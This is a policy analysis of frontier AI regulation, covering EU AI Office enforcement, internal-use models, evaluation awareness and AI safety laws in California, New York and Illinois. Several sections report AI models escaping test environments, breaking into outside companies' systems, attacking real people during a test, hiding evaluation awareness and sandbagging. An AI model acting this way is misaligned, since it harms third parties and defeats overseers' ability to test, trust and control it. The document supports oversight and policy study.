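The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, both companies volunteered documents. Euronews reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more. The requests cover security, among other topics, including whether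 the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall may achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin said that a company can claim it has shut the model down and moved to another one (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He suggested that regulators instead specify safeguards, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem.

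Reporting has already failed at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required, according to Soares. The duty already applied in May, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. The office also has limited capacity to find such cases itself. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

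In these early actions, officials are asking about topics the code covers, but there is no decision yet on what counts as an inadequate framework or an unacceptable risk.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer may keep its most capable model for internal use, for instance to write code or design the next model. Such a model can still be dangerous, because one that helps run the company's research may have access to its computers and unreleased models, with less outside scrutiny than a public chatbot receives.

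The code partly covers such models. A company's framework has to take account of models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. Companies commit to running lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, and to protecting the model against theft and sabotage, including by the model itself. They also have to describe how they use their models to develop, supervise or evaluate other models.

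The code ties its most demanding duties to release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for research until September and then sells access to it. The lighter tests and security measures apply from the start, but the code guarantees a full assessment only before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office may not receive the report until September. If the company never releases the model, the report may never be due.

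The legal basis is also disputed. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reported that lawyers argue this exemption puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is a law about products, and that its concepts assume someone has put a product on the market or into service.

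The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a company cannot prevent a dangerous release if it starts assessing the model just before launch. The lawyers' reading is closer to the wording of the definition. Until a court decides, the code commits companies more firmly on internal models than the Act does, but the AI Office can enforce only the Act.

The drafters already had guidance on closed development, which the Partnership on AI had treated as a separate category in 2023, but they could not extend the AI Act through a voluntary code. US state laws on safety frameworks deal with internal use differently.

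### Tests that can cause the harm they look for

The code relies most on evaluations, and in 2026 evaluations themselves led to incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Google also reported that one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

The code makes this problem harder to avoid because it calls for testing models with few safeguards and realistic tools. This is right in principle, because a gentler test could miss a dangerous ability. But the security commitments focus on theft and unauthorised access to the model. They mention sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out, but an agent can attack another company's server without copying itself. The general commitment on loss of control and the rules on incident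 reports cover such an attack, but the code does not set out measures for isolating a dangerous test from the internet in as much detail as its measures for protecting the model.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluations also assume that a model behaves in a test much as it will in use, which is becoming harder to defend. Alignment evaluations examine what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's work if it had the chance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

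A model does not always mention that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who finds no mention of a test in a model's written reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the model took the situation to be real.

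There is some evidence that a model can behave better because it suspects it is being tested, though suspicion alone does not prove this effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

A worst case illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a harmful tendency, which would appear in 90% of tests that the model took for real. If the model never suspects a test, one clean result lowers the chance to about 1%:

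(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

Now suppose the model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The tendency would appear in only 3.6% of tests (0.04 × 0.9), so a clean result would tell the developer almost nothing:

(0.1 × 0.964) / (0.1 × 0.964 + 0.9) = 9.7%

Repeating the test a hundred times would produce about four runs that the model takes for real, but this helps only if its suspicion varies by chance. If the only tests it takes for real are the least realistic or the easiest ones, those four runs would provide little evidence about its behavior in real use.

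A developer cannot dismiss a failed safety test on the ground that the model knew it was a test, though it can't rely much on a passed one either. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

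The problem is less serious for tests of ability. A model can deliberately do badly on a biology test, which researchers call sandbagging, but testers can often draw out a hidden ability by training the model on similar tasks. The code's tiers on weapons and cyberattacks depend mainly on ability, so judgements about them are more reliable than judgements about loss of control, which depend heavily on how a model tends to behave when unobserved.

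The 2025 code already covers models that detect an evaluation and underperform. It counts this as deception and requires testers to minimise the risk. Testers should also document how a test differs from real conditions. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes evaluations weaker evidence and gets harder to detect as models become more capable. The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art". The standard can therefore rise without a new text, but this helps little if the best available methods are not good enough.

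Companies can rely less on tests by monitoring models in use, releasing them in stages and limiting what the models can access. The code includes or encourages all three. It also requires a larger safety margin when the evidence is uncertain, but gives no rule for how much larger. A developer could therefore call the remaining risk acceptable even if its model identifies almost every alignment test as a likely test, and the AI Office would have to show that the margin was too small.

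## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2018 California's legislature endorsed a set of principles that address some of the most serious risks of advanced AI, but the endorsement was not binding. In 2025 it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties if they don't follow it.

The 23 principles came from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One of them calls for strict control of AI systems that can improve or copy themselves. Under another, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization", as quoted in the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The Legislature's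 earlier resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), supported them only as "guiding values". It passed the State Senate unanimously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

Legislators introduced the endorsement again in 2023. A California Assembly committee called the new text "virtually identical" to the old one, and the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records no step after the resolution's referral to a Senate committee. Unanimous agreement was easy because the text imposed no costs on anyone. There was much more difficulty over the next bill, which would have imposed substantial costs on companies.

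### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), a developer would have had to:

1. be able to shut the model down completely, before starting to train it
2. write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it
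3. assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon
4. withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable
5. hire an independent auditor every year.

The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. A court judging this could have considered whether the company's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models, so good practice at one company would have put legal pressure on the others.

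The penalties rose with the cost of the model's computing. For a model whose computing cost $200 million, the developer could have owed $20 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and $60 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider where people would use a system.

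Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Both bills use the same computing threshold and take no account of where people use a model, two features he criticized in his veto message. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers, so the veto message does little to explain why one failed and the other passed.

### What legislators took from the governor's experts

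After the veto, Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The resulting report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill. It mainly argued that companies disclosed too little to be governed well. On a 2024 transparency index, the major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks. The report favoured public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who were then helping to write the EU's code of practice.

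The link to SB 53 is unusually well documented. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), Wiener announced that new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. *California SB 53* (2025) credits the group in its opening findings and repeats one of the report's eight principles word for word.

Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". Another finding in SB 53 repeats this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. The law does not require these evaluations either, though developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors. SB 53 also omits the legal protection that the report recommended for outside researchers who test models.

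The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by companies weakened the bill. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, and no shutdown or audit requirement. It did keep several of SB 1047's other ideas, including the published safety document and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

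### How SB 53 works

The law covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the usual estimate, a model with a trillion adjustable values would exceed the law's threshold if it trained on 20 trillion tokens. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents.

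A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
2. setting thresholds for dangerous abilities
3. reducing the risks it finds
4. reviewing those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
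6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased models from theft
8. responding to incidents
9. making sure its staff follow the framework
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. Like the EU's code, the law deals directly with advanced-AI risks.

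The first item on the list gives nonstate forums a standing role in the law. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could count as an industry consensus, and so could a future IEEE standard. But SB 53 does not define industry consensus or name any document. A developer only has to describe its approach to incorporating such practices, so it could openly follow the weakest guidance available. Colorado's repealed law, by contrast, named two frameworks and gave companies legal credit for following them.

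SB 53 is stronger than the EU's code on models that never leave the company. The code guarantees a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. If a company trained a model in January and used it only for internal research until September, officials might receive two or three summaries before the model went on sale. However, the developer may choose another "reasonable schedule", and a developer that assesses less has less to send.

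The whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an agent copying files off company systems would not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law might still help. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments.

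These employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version replaces most of the original bill with text from California's law.

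Copying from California's law left a wrong cross-reference in New York's. California's law puts the duty to send summaries about internal use in its section on transparency. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts that duty in its section on reporting, but the clause that keeps the summaries confidential still refers to the section on transparency. A court would probably read the clause as if it cited the right section.

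Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares the three laws with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, described "in detail" | Yes |
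| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries on internal use | No | Every three months, or on the company's schedule | Every three months, or as the state agrees | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, some contractors | Safety staff | Not in the act | Safety staff |
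| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts. But New York, unlike California, has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. Developers fund the office. Its rulemaking power could matter more than any single duty in the table if the office has capable staff.

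Illinois included the outside audit that California had cut. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Even so, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as it does under the EU's code. State officials see only a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full one. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a poor framework.

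OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. Both companies already had frameworks, so the main extra burden on them was the audit. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 contains no such protection.

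Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. This is convincing for published frameworks, since a document on a company's website is available in every state. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so few large developers could avoid them.

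### Promises that a company can rewrite

Before 2026, a developer could drop a voluntary commitment without telling anyone. These laws make such commitments enforceable. A company can now face a penalty for ignoring the framework it publishes or for misleading the public about whether it is complying.

The weakness is that the developer writes the commitments it must keep, and can change them. Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model that can guide a beginner through making a virus until outside experts have tried and failed to break the safeguards. Its new model reaches that level when a rival is about to launch. If the developer releases the model without the outside test, it breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But it could first amend the framework to let its own staff do the test, and then release the model legally.

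The developer would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which could be after the release. None of the three laws sets a standard for the justification. The report that accompanies a new model would give the public one earlier clue, because it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

Supporters of this approach can reply that no legislature knows which tests will be right in two years, so fixed requirements could soon be useless or harmful. If a company publicly weakens its commitments, employees, customers and journalists can also compare the old and new versions, and other states can respond. These are good arguments for letting companies revise their methods, but weaker ones for letting them lower the level of safety they promised. SB 1047 would have let a developer change its protocol while still requiring it to take reasonable care.

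The laws may also discourage specific promises, because a vague one such as "we will use appropriate outside expertise" is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than "we will not release the model until five outside experts have tested it." SB 1047 would have required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to check. The nearest surviving equivalent is New York's requirement for a description "in detail", and the state's new office could make that requirement more effective.

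### The first year of SB 53

The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of the law's effect, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. The quality of the frameworks would be a better measure. The 31% average for disclosures on reducing risk could serve as a baseline, although the EU's code could also contribute to higher scores in later years.

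There is little public evidence of enforcement so far, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

The best test of the incident rules came from outside the reporting system, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Wiener called that a mistake.

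A break-in at another company that injures nobody is not a "critical safety incident" under California's law. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer can also count, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to such a break-in.

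SB 1047 might have covered the attack. Its definition included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but the bill did not require that anyone had been hurt.

This gap undermines the main argument for SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide on stricter rules. Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who worked on the governor's 2025 report, are among its co-authors, so it partly assesses their own idea. The idea is reasonable, but a law meant to gather evidence should require reports of the break-ins that prompted calls for stricter rules.

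California may be moving beyond disclosure requirements. On 18 November 2026 the state released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards could fix SB 53's central weakness if they set a minimum that a company cannot lower by editing its own framework.

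### Federal bills and the threat to state law

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three states has a regulator with that power.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
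| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models cause unintentionally |

None of these proposals would override stronger state laws. The White House, by contrast, has issued an executive order against state AI laws that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could stop a state from enforcing one, and a state that needs the broadband money may hesitate to pass another AI law.

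The three states' laws allow for a future federal law in different ways. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. New York can do the same, but developers must send the state copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole act by following an approved federal scheme, but only if that scheme requires independent audits. A federal law without audits would therefore leave Illinois's audit requirement in force unless Congress expressly overrode it.
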